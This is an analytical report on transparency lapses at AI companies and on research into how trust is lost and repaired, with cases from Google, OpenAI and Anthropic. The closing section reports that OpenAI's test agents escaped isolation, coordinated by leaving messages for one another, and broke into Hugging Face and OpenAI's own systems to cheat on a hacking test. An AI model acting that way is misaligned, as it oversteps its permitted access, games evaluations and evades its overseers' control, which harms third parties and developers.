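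A company can score low without having broken its commitments, because only one of the eight was about reporting to the public. A company with excellent security also has good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. Silence is stronger evidence that a company hasn't done the work if a company that had done it would be likely to say so. Suppose only 20% of companies with a programme against insider theft would mention it publicly, and companies without one never would. If you start with a 50% estimate that a company has a programme, its silence should lower that only to 44%. But if 95% of companies that had tested a new model for dangerous abilities would publish the results when they released it, silence on release day should lower your estimate that the company ran the tests from 50% to about 5%.

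A high score is limited evidence too, because the study measured what companies published. OpenAI scored highest at the end of the year in which reporters revealed that it had been stopping former employees from criticising it. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they did about each part of it. If that became normal, publishing nothing would look much worse than it does now.

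### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In 2023 it had agreed at the White House to publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. In May 2024 it also signed the pledges reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised "public transparency" about how they assess risks, and promised to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved.

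Google told reporters on 2 April that a safety report on its latest AI model was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The next day, its head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production version. But TIME points out that Google had already given the model to all its free users. Google published a short model card on 16 April. On 28 April it added 17 pages of test results, which described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

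That August, 63 British lawmakers signed the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

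Google's best defence is that none of these pledges set a deadline, and it did publish the results. In April it had called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). But a safety report most helps people who are deciding whether to use or allow a model, and this one came after millions of people could already use it. For almost five weeks, outsiders had only Google's word that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suspected that Google had not finished testing, though he allowed that it might have adopted a policy of publishing later. Google says it ran its tests before the release.

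The complaint about Google's disclosure of outside testing is stronger. Its April documents mentioned external testers without naming them, and the company did not answer when reporters asked whether governments had tested the model. In August it told TIME that it had given the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. The Seoul pledges don't clearly require government testing before release, since they ask companies to consider outside results "as appropriate". They do require companies to explain who took part, and Google took five months to do so. Google's statement that the institute's checks were part of its "development process" was also misleading to anyone who didn't know that the institute received the model after release.

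Other companies did no better. OpenAI published its safety report on a tool called Deep Research 22 days after releasing it. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by late August. PauseAI UK focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Agreements that silenced former employees

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox's first report, as quoted by Willison. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, shares they had already earned that could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI gave some employees seven days to sign, according to documents obtained by Vox. When one man refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead warned him that he would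 be unable to sell them.

Sam Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. But Vox found his signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company power to cancel employees' shares. Signing them gave Altman the opportunity to know about the provision, but doesn't prove that he did, because chief executives sign many documents written by lawyers. OpenAI's chief strategy officer admitted that staff had noticed the problem about a month before it became public.

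Within a week of the apology, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. A spokesperson told CNBC (in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles) that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released a majority of past employees from the ban.

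Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, along with a clause forbidding people to mention them. The company first addressed this publicly in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that he knew of such agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recognised that its routine use of these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them. He said that former employees were free to disclose that they had signed such an agreement, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

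McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people from mentioning them. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his was "very explicit". McCandlish's statement could be literally true if other agreements were vaguer, but it gave the impression that the secrecy was a drafting error.

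OpenAI's practice was harsher because it threatened to take away something people had already earned, whereas a severance agreement usually offers departing employees something extra for signing. But Anthropic had less excuse for its delay, because it had watched the scandal at OpenAI for two months.

Both companies' secret agreements also damaged evidence that outsiders depend on. Former employees know a company from the inside and no longer need to please it, so outsiders can learn something from how much they complain. The agreements made a lack of complaints an unreliable sign that little was wrong, and outsiders couldn't allow for this without knowing the agreements existed. Anyone who thought well of OpenAI or Anthropic before mid-2024 partly because their former staff said so little has reason to reconsider.

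### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI published in November 2024 to measure AI progress. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after this announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

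Epoch did most of the explaining. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, wrote in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported Epoch's plan to withhold some of them from OpenAI for independent tests.

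This does not show that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. The lapse was that people had to interpret an impressive score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. A reader who knew that would have waited for Epoch's own result. The lack of disclosure hurt the mathematicians more, because some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI if they had known.

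### "Not consistently candid"

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Employees revolted, and within a week Altman was back and most of the board had left.

The directors' statement also lacked candour, because they made a grave accusation without giving staff, investors or the public any evidence for it. They may have had good reasons, such as the risk of a lawsuit or a wish to protect the people who had complained. But outsiders could not tell whether Altman had concealed something dangerous or had merely irritated his directors. OpenAI's next board commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale and in March 2024 published a summary, but not the full findings. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and Altman's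 conduct did not require his removal.

More evidence emerged at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that there was no single cause for the firing. She described a pattern of behaviour concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

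Altman disagreed with these accounts, testifying that he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for his firing and that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to the Daily Journal. Their change of mind is weak evidence that they were wrong about him, because by then the company was facing collapse. Sutskever now runs a rival firm, which gives him a motive to criticise Altman, but he wrote the memo while he was still at OpenAI. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), declared to the court in 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of company practices.

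The trial also showed how a true statement can mislead. In 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer pointed out that Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest in the company. That interest would have mattered to a senator who wanted to know whether Altman stood to profit.

OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not clear Altman of dishonesty. According to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, the jury focused on whether Musk had sued in time. The judge adopted the jury's conclusion and dismissed the claims. Several people who worked closely with Altman described similar behaviour under oath. Their testimony is much better evidence than the board's original sentence, though some of them had quarrelled with him.

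### Anthropic and effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many of its members think AI is a grave danger. When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about the movement in 2025, she said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

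Critics found this hard to believe. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the effective altruism movement's largest funders. Her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign an effective altruist pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, and Askell was the 67th. Three of the movement's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic, and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

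Nothing the two women said was clearly false. People can leave a movement or dislike its label, and only Amodei knows whether she identifies with it. An Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist thought the quotations were misleading on their own, but added that journalists can make anyone look bad by picking out a few remarks. The employee also wished the company were less evasive about its ties. Anthropic had an obvious motive to be evasive, since one of those three donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraud conviction had badly damaged the movement's reputation.

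Anthropic's failure to acknowledge its ties to effective altruism is a minor lapse compared with the secret agreements, because anyone could look up most of the connections. But effective altruists fund and staff many of the groups that assess AI companies, so a reader may want to know about the ties before accepting those groups' praise of Anthropic. The company could have acknowledged the ties in one sentence and added that its leaders no longer use the label.

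### When secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to withhold more than the details of how they guard their model weights. Full results from a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. Publishing training methods would give them to rivals. Employees are entitled to privacy about their health, pay and families. Some critics quoted Daniela Amodei's wedding website to show how close she was to effective altruism. Others in the movement agreed with the point but thought it was unfair to quote the website.

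A company can also give these reasons when it is only avoiding embarrassment. The Seoul pledges allow companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their own governments. Secrecy is probably justified if the company can say who would be harmed by disclosure, publishes whatever would not cause that harm, lets someone independent see the rest, and also withholds flattering facts of the same kind.

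Protecting model weights is the clearest case for secrecy, but even there the test requires some disclosure. Anthropic has disclosed that it has a programme against insider threats without giving details that would help someone evade it. Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had published something on each of their three indicators for weight security, so complete silence is hard to defend on security grounds.

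Google had no good reason to delay publishing its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It evidently didn't think them too dangerous to release, since it eventually published 17 pages of them, and it had advertised the model's best benchmark scores on the first day. Epoch could have told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding in confidence, even if OpenAI wanted to hide its investment in mathematics from competitors. Once OpenAI was boasting about the score, it no longer had that reason to leave out the funding.

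The exit agreements are the clearest case of unjustified secrecy. An ordinary confidentiality clause protects trade secrets without banning criticism, and hiding the ban protected only the company. The OpenAI board had a better reason to withhold its evidence, which included complaints from staff about their own chief executive. But it could have described one or two of the incidents without naming the staff.

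## Why lost trust is slow to return

Many risk researchers think trust is easier to destroy than to create. Their hypothesis, called the asymmetry principle, is that events that lower trust affect it more than events that raise it. If they are right, a company that breaks a promise or hides an embarrassing fact cannot make up for it with one equally good act. Experiments give the principle some support, but the size of the effect varies a lot with what people already believe and what kind of news they hear.

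### Imagined news about a nuclear plant

The best-known evidence is a survey by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who discussed it in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). He gave 103 people 45 imagined news items about the management of a nuclear power plant, 26 good and 19 bad. According to the survey's data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), they rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers if nothing else had happened.

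Eiser and White (2006) report a reanalysis of the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average piece of bad news lowered trust by 4.73 and the average piece of good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and drunk employees lowered trust the most. The good news that raised it the most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Five years without problems ranked only in the middle of the list.

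Slovic thought bad events affect trust more than good ones partly because they are easier to notice. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, but it is hard to say how many good events make up a day of safe operation. His survey can't show how much of the difference comes from this, because the good and bad items were not matched opposites and he asked about an industry that many people already feared. Few kinds of good management, for example, are as good as falsifying records is bad.

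### What people already believe, and what kind of news they hear

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested whether bad news affects trust more than good news in itself or only when it confirms existing fears. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about good and bad events involving genetically modified (GM) food, which public opinion there leaned against. Bad events affected trust more than good ones. Most of this difference arose because people with clear views for or against GM food interpreted the events to fit those views. But bad events still had more effect among people in the middle, who had no strong view to confirm.

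The reputation of an industry matters for the same reason. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared news about nuclear power with news about the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably. Bad news outweighed good news for nuclear power, but good news tended to have the larger effect for drug companies. Even a real disaster may change minds less than one would expect. Shortly before the Chernobyl accident, Eiser had surveyed people about a nuclear plant some 16 kilometres away. When he and his colleagues surveyed them again after the accident, opposition had grown only modestly, and people's old attitudes still predicted their new ones well.

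Prior beliefs don't always slow the return of trust. In *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025) showed 204 employees in Switzerland a job interview with a candidate who had sent a sensitive email to a whole department. She either apologised or denied that it was her fault, and the denial made a worse impression. Participants then learned that she had helped to keep a local volleyball club going, and their trust rose by about as much after the denial as after the apology.

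White and Eiser also found that the asymmetry is weaker for policies, which cover many occasions, than for single events. They sorted Slovic's items into policies and events, then ran a new study with items written to test the difference. The table shows the average change in trust in nuclear managers, ignoring its direction.

| | Bad event | Good event | Bad policy | Good policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
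| Slovic's data (maximum 7) | 5.10 | 2.50 | 4.35 | 3.64 |
| New study (maximum 3) | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.68 | 1.69 |

In the new study, a good policy raised trust as much as a bad one lowered it. Participants had to accept that the imaginary managers followed their policies. The result looks encouraging for AI companies whose policies people believe, but a company that has withdrawn one safety policy will find it harder to gain as much trust from the next.

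People may also react more strongly to how someone treats them than to what they read. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had students play a two-round game in which they could take a safe payment or risk letting a partner divide a larger sum. After an unfair division, students' willingness to take the risk fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale, while a fair one raised it by only 0.40. Other students, who only read a description, reacted about equally to good and bad information. The difference between the effects of unfair and fair treatment was barely significant, and Slovic found that bad events affected trust more than good ones even among people who had only read about them, so the idea needs more testing. If it holds up, someone who joined a company because of a promise will react more strongly when the company breaks it than someone who only read about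 it in the news.

Outside the laboratory, public confidence has sometimes recovered quickly. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) reports that in 1996, 40% of people in the UK had confidence in those who develop and regulate biotechnology. The figure fell to 34% in 1999, after reports that GM potatoes had harmed rats and that GM maize might kill monarch butterflies. By 2002 it had risen to 50%. Press coverage had become rarer and more positive by then, which may explain the recovery. These figures cover whole groups, such as industry and universities, so they don't show whether trust in any particular company recovered.

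### A trust game with and without lies

None of these studies followed one relationship for more than two rounds, but *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed relationships for seven rounds of a game played for money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The 262 participants thought their partners were real, but the researchers had scripted the partners' moves. The partner gave back nothing in the first two rounds and $9, an even split, in the other five.

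Partners also lied to half of the participants. Before the first round, the partner promised to return $12, and before the second, to "really" do it this time. Before the third round, some partners promised to return $9 every time from then on, some apologised, some did both and some sent no message. The table shows the share of participants who would pass the money in the long run, calculated from the researchers' estimates of long-run earnings.

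| Message before round three | Partner had been selfish | Partner had been selfish and lied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% |

Selfishness alone did little lasting harm to trust, but lying did a lot. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. "Never" is a strong claim to base on a few rounds of good behaviour. With only 30 to 39 people in each group, the differences between the messages could be chance, but the gap between 89% and 52% is too large to dismiss as chance so easily.

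If the partner had not lied, a promise made trust return faster, raising the share of people who passed the money in round three by 58 percentage points. Most of this advantage had gone by round six, because by then the partner's conduct had also won over people who had received no promise. After lies, the same promise raised the share by only about 7 points. The apology had no clear effect on its own, but it was short, offered no compensation and did not mention the lies.

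After the game, participants rated their partner's honesty, integrity and reliability. Making and keeping the promise in round three improved these ratings much less if the partner had lied earlier. Among partners who had not lied, those who made the promise and kept it scored 4.77 out of 7, compared with 3.48 for those who behaved identically without promising anything. Among partners who had lied, the scores were 2.65 and 2.21.

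Lying paid at first, and the second lie worked even though the first had just been exposed. Partners who lied earned an average of $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for those who were merely selfish. After that, the liars earned about $2.50 less per round than the selfish partners, so three rounds of lower trust were enough to wipe out their gain.

The game made recovery easier than it often is in life. Participants learned what their partner would have returned even when they kept the money themselves, whereas someone who stops dealing with a company may never find out that it has improved. The partner also lied about intending to return the $12. There is only weak evidence that Anthropic made promises it never meant to keep, but critics who believe it did will discount its new promises, much as the deceived players discounted their partner's.

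### What one dropped promise costs

Trust can fall quickly and return slowly even if nobody is biased. Suppose reliable companies drop an expensive promise 10% of the time and unreliable ones drop it 70%. You think the odds are 4 to 1 that a certain company is reliable. The table uses Bayes' rule to update those odds.

| What the company does | Likelihood ratio | Odds that it is reliable | Probability |
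| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | – | 4 | 80% |
| Drops an expensive promise | 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Keeps an expensive promise | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Keeps another | 3 | 5.14 | 84% |

One dropped promise does more damage than one kept promise can repair, because even unreliable companies keep 30% of their expensive promises. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests a similar explanation for how people treat advice. Someone who expects accurate advice has reason to reconsider that expectation after one bad error, but someone who expects erratic advice isn't surprised when some of it is right.

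Keeping promises that require almost no sacrifice repairs trust far more slowly. Suppose reliable companies keep 95% of such promises, for example to publish a report on time, and unreliable companies keep 90%. Each kept promise then multiplies the odds that the company is reliable by only 1.06, and the company would have to keep 36 of them to bring you back to 80% confidence. At one every three months, that would take nine years.

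The large drop from 80% to 36% is balanced by a smaller but more likely rise. Before you know what the company will do, you should give it a 78% chance of keeping its promise. If it does, your confidence rises by 12 points, and if it doesn't, your confidence falls by 44. On average, then, you should expect your confidence to stay where it is.

The model leaves out the reasons for dropping a promise. Four AI companies loosened similar pledges, probably because of competition, so perhaps half of all reliable companies would have dropped a promise to pause. In that case, the company's decision should lower your confidence in it only from 80% to 74%, but you also should not have relied much on the promise. The model also treats a company that gives notice and explains its decision the same as one that drops a promise quietly.

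Real companies can change, unlike the two fixed types in the example. New leaders or new rivals make an old record less informative, whether it was good or bad. A company may also behave well for reasons that have little to do with reliability. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* describes the common explanation that good acts reveal less about character than bad ones because people also do them to manipulate others or to meet social expectations. A company has more reason to behave well just after a scandal. If 60% of unreliable companies would keep an expensive promise while everyone was watching, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the company would have to keep five promises instead of two.

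### Why good evidence is scarce

The example assumes that outsiders see every promise the company keeps, but most good conduct at an AI company is not visible to the public. If its engineers find and fix a dangerous fault before a release, outsiders will probably hear about it only from the company, whose word they now doubt. They are more likely to hear about a lapse from journalists or former employees. In Slovic's survey, news that there was no evidence of the plant withholding information was among the good news that raised trust least.

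The incentives behind a lapse usually outlast it. When Schweitzer and colleagues told participants that the last round had come, significantly fewer of them passed the money to their partner, even though the partner had by then behaved well for four rounds. With no rounds left, the partner had nothing to lose by keeping everything. AI companies could be in a similar position if they came to think winning the race mattered more than their reputation. James and Marks note that the developers of a technology also have a standing incentive to overstate its benefits and understate its risks, which gives the public good grounds for caution. Both incentives would remain if a company replaced its chief executive.

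Tests under real pressure are also rare. Outsiders can judge a promise to stop training a model only when the model becomes dangerous and rivals carry on, which might happen once in several years or never. If such a test came every three years, the two kept promises in the example would take six years to observe. A company can also change its promise before a test comes, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and then outsiders never learn what it would have done. Anthropic's current pause in releases could become a real test if it lasts long enough for the company to lose customers.

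### When slow recovery is reasonable

For these reasons, it is often rational to stay wary for years after a serious lapse, so lasting wariness doesn't have to mean that people are bad at forgiving. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, asked participants to predict whether strangers would give someone painful electric shocks in return for money. The researchers generated the strangers' choices to be as informative about nasty strangers as about nice ones. Participants felt less certain about the nasty strangers and changed their minds about them more readily.

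In a further experiment with 364 people, the strangers' behaviour suddenly improved or got worse. When it improved, participants revised their opinion of nasty strangers more than of nice ones. But a change for the worse changed opinions roughly twice as much as an equal change for the better, so people seem to give bad behaviour some extra weight. The wrongs were mild, and participants saw every choice the strangers made, whereas nobody outside an AI company can see every choice the company makes.

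Wariness of a developer becomes bias when nothing the developer does could reduce it. If you would trust Anthropic less for ending its pause early, you have to trust it at least slightly more if the pause continues. A critic who would call ending the pause greed and continuing it a publicity stunt is not treating either as evidence. People can also count one lapse several times, such as by lowering their trust again with every new article about OpenAI's exit agreements.

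It can be reasonable to interpret news in the light of earlier beliefs. An anonymous accusation against a company with a good record deserves more doubt than the same accusation against a company with a bad one. But someone who believes the accusation only because they already distrust the company is mistaken to then treat it as a new reason for distrust. Eiser and White describe how people dismiss bad news about a source they trust as unreliable or as an exception. Supporters of an AI company who do this will keep trusting it for too long.

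Reliance and trust can also recover at different speeds. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people working with an AI system performed as well as before once its errors stopped, but did not report trusting it any more than they had during the errors. Customers who return to a company after a lapse may likewise not have regained their trust in it.

When a mistake could be catastrophic, people should instead think better of a company well before they rely on it. A regulator might want to be 95% sure that a company is reliable before letting it run a dangerous experiment unsupervised. In the example, the company would have to keep four expensive promises after its lapse to reach that level. But the regulator was only 80% sure before the lapse, so it should have been supervising the company even then.

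## What repairs trust after a lapse

After a lapse, a company can explain what happened, apologise, deny the charge, pay compensation, punish the people responsible, replace its leaders, invite an outside investigation or accept binding rules. Most research on these responses measures whether people think better of the offender afterwards, which is a matter of reputation. Trust is repaired only when people trust the offender again and are right to, because it has become more competent or more honest, or has shown that it already was.

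A company can restore its reputation through a campaign without changing anything, and it can also correct all its faults without anyone noticing. To judge whether a measure gives people reason to trust the company again, it helps to ask how likely an unreformed company would have been to take it. Nearly any company would apologise after a scandal, but few would let a critic read their internal records.

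### Explanation, apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter had heard that she once understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and took responsibility, saying it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students also read that the state accountancy board had found her either guilty or innocent.

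The table shows how willing participants were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two rows come from a pilot study with 71 other students. Each later pair of rows also comes from a different group of people, so small differences mean little.

| | Accused of ignorance | Accused of cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the accusation | 5.28 | 4.84 |
| After the accusation | 3.26 | 2.00 |
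| She apologises | 4.56 | 3.57 |
| She denies it | 4.22 | 4.45 |
| She apologises, and the board finds her guilty | 4.21 | 4.07 |
| She denies it, and the board finds her guilty | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| She apologises, and the board finds her innocent | 5.20 | 4.38 |
| She denies it, and the board finds her innocent | 5.31 | 5.67 |

Without a ruling, an apology worked slightly better after a competence lapse, and a denial worked clearly better after an integrity lapse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. A good accountant can make a mistake, so she loses little trust by admitting one, and her promise to do better is believable. But most people think an honest accountant would never cheat, so if she apologizes for cheating, they conclude that she is dishonest. Fuoli et al. report that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found this pattern.

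A company accused of dishonesty takes a risk if it denies everything, because it may later be found guilty. After the board ruled against the accountant, participants were far less willing to hire her if she had denied the charge than if she had apologised. But when the board found her guilty of cheating, they rated her integrity about the same whether she had denied it (2.72 out of 7) or apologised (2.63). Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for false denials and suggest that managers give more credit for honesty.

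A denial is weak evidence of innocence because guilty people deny things too. The board could examine the accountant's files, but when an AI company denies something, it often holds most of the records that could prove it wrong. Employees who know the truth may still contradict it.

The experiment also shows that the explanation for a lapse matters. The tax return was equally wrong in both versions, but willingness to hire fell much further when the accusation was cheating. Companies therefore have a motive to describe dishonesty as a mistake, as Anthropic seemed to do when it called the secrecy terms in some exit agreements "unclear". An explanation is better evidence if it includes details that others can check, because giving a false one is then riskier.

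### Compensation, punishment and new leaders

Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, tested two responses that go beyond words. Penance means accepting a loss to make amends, and regulation means accepting controls that make a repeat less likely. In two of the four experiments, participants played a money game with a virtual partner who once kept everything they had earned together. In the other two, they judged a fictional chief executive who asked employees to take a pay cut and then broke a promise to share the sacrifice.

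Penance, regulation and apologies could all repair trust, but only to the extent that participants thought the offender was sorry. In one of the experiments, participants considered signs of repentance more informative after a competence lapse than after an integrity lapse. This makes sense, because a dishonest person might fake remorse.

A company's apparent remorse is a poor guide to whether it will repeat a lapse. A chief executive may be ashamed and still leave in place the bonus scheme that caused the lapse. Outsiders learn more by asking what the company has changed and how hard the change would be to reverse.

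The size of a payment should matter too. Imada et al. (2023) tested whether adding a trivial sum to an apology would weaken it, and found that it neither helped nor hurt. Almost any company can afford a trivial sum, so paying it is not evidence of good intentions. Compensation is still worthwhile because victims get something back even if they never trust the company again. When OpenAI stopped enforcing most of its exit agreements in 2024, former employees regained their freedom to criticise it, whatever they thought of its motives.

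Punishing or replacing people helps repair trust if they caused the lapse. Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, warn that companies may use scapegoats to keep blame away from the rest of the organisation. They give the example of Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses destroyed Barings Bank. He seemed to act alone, but weak controls and poor management gave him the opportunity, and firing him would not have fixed either.

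### Accepting an outside monitor

An offender can also let outsiders monitor it. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, tested whether it matters who proposes the monitoring. They gave 198 Japanese students a real newspaper report about a company recalling electric pianos that might give people a shock. Participants then read an invented sequel in which the company let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory, and promised to close the factory if the committee caught it deceiving them. The committee found nothing wrong and disbanded. In half the copies the company had volunteered for the inspections, and in the other half it had given in to demands from the government and consumer groups. Participants rated its motives more favorably when it had volunteered (3.81 on a five-point scale) than when it had not (2.77).

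In a second experiment, 313 students read about a fast-food chain that had bought chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. This time some participants read nothing about monitoring, and everyone rated the chain before and after the bad news.

| | Monitoring offered | Monitoring demanded | No monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in trust in its motives | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
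| Change in trust in its ability | −0.12 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Intention to eat there afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Voluntary monitoring brought trust almost back to where it started, while monitoring under pressure did no better than none. But participants were equally willing to eat at the restaurant after either kind of monitoring. Monitoring that the chain had resisted apparently made the food seem safe enough without improving participants' opinion of the chain, so it restored what this report calls reliance but not trust.

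A third experiment found something similar with real money. Each of 44 students decided how much of 500 yen to hand to a partner, who could triple it and then either return to share it or leave with it. The partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, first left his wallet and phone in the room, either at his own suggestion or because the experimenter told him to. Participants handed over about the same amount in both cases. The experimenter then pretended that leaving the valuables had been a mistake, returned them and restarted the game. Participants now gave more if the partner had offered to leave his valuables and less if he had been told to.

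These are small studies of students, and most participants only read a story. The stories also made it obvious whether the company had volunteered, whereas a real company often makes its offer just as people start to demand it. Voluntary monitoring had the largest effect on participants who already liked the company, so it may do least for the critics a company most needs to convince.

### How companies recover

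Gillespie and Dietz argue that findings about individuals don't transfer directly to organisations, where many people share the blame and a single gesture is rarely enough. They propose four stages for winning back the trust of a company's own employees, who know more than outsiders and are harder to fool:

1. **Immediate response.** The company quickly acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and stops whatever is still dangerous.
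2. **Diagnosis.** It finds out what went wrong throughout the organisation and publishes the results.
3. **Reform.** It apologises for what the diagnosis shows to be its fault, compensates victims and corrects the causes.
4. **Evaluation.** It checks whether the reforms worked and makes further changes if they did not.

In Gillespie and Dietz's model of trust repair, a full apology comes only in the third stage, because a company that apologises before it knows the causes may apologise for the wrong thing. They expect controls on bad conduct to work better after integrity lapses, and displays of competence to work better after competence lapses. They also think reforms must be consistent with each other, since a new ethics course will not convince employees whose pay still depends on hitting targets by any means. The model draws on earlier research and case studies, but they did not test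 it.

The German engineering company Siemens is a well-studied example of a recovery. Police raided its offices in 2006 while investigating bribes it had paid to win contracts around the world. Its chairman and chief executive both left in 2007, and Siemens hired a chief executive from outside for the first time. It commissioned a law firm to investigate and offered an amnesty to employees who disclosed what they knew. In 2008 it agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities and accepted an outside monitor. The US government continued to treat it as a responsible contractor. Siemens went through all four stages, but it made so many changes at once, and under so much legal pressure, that nobody can say which worked.

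A good response to a lapse can restore a company's reputation too early, as BP's did. BP first blamed individual employees for the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. It later accepted responsibility and compensated bereaved families, which industry commentators called "very brave", according to Gillespie and Dietz. The official investigation found poor maintenance, too little training and management failures. In 2010, BP's negligence contributed to the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The admission and the payments were decent, but they were not evidence that BP had become safer.

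### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, able to run programs and pursue a task without a person directing each step. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate got onto the internet, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, mainly to cheat on the test. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

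OpenAI responded quickly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July. But an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed.

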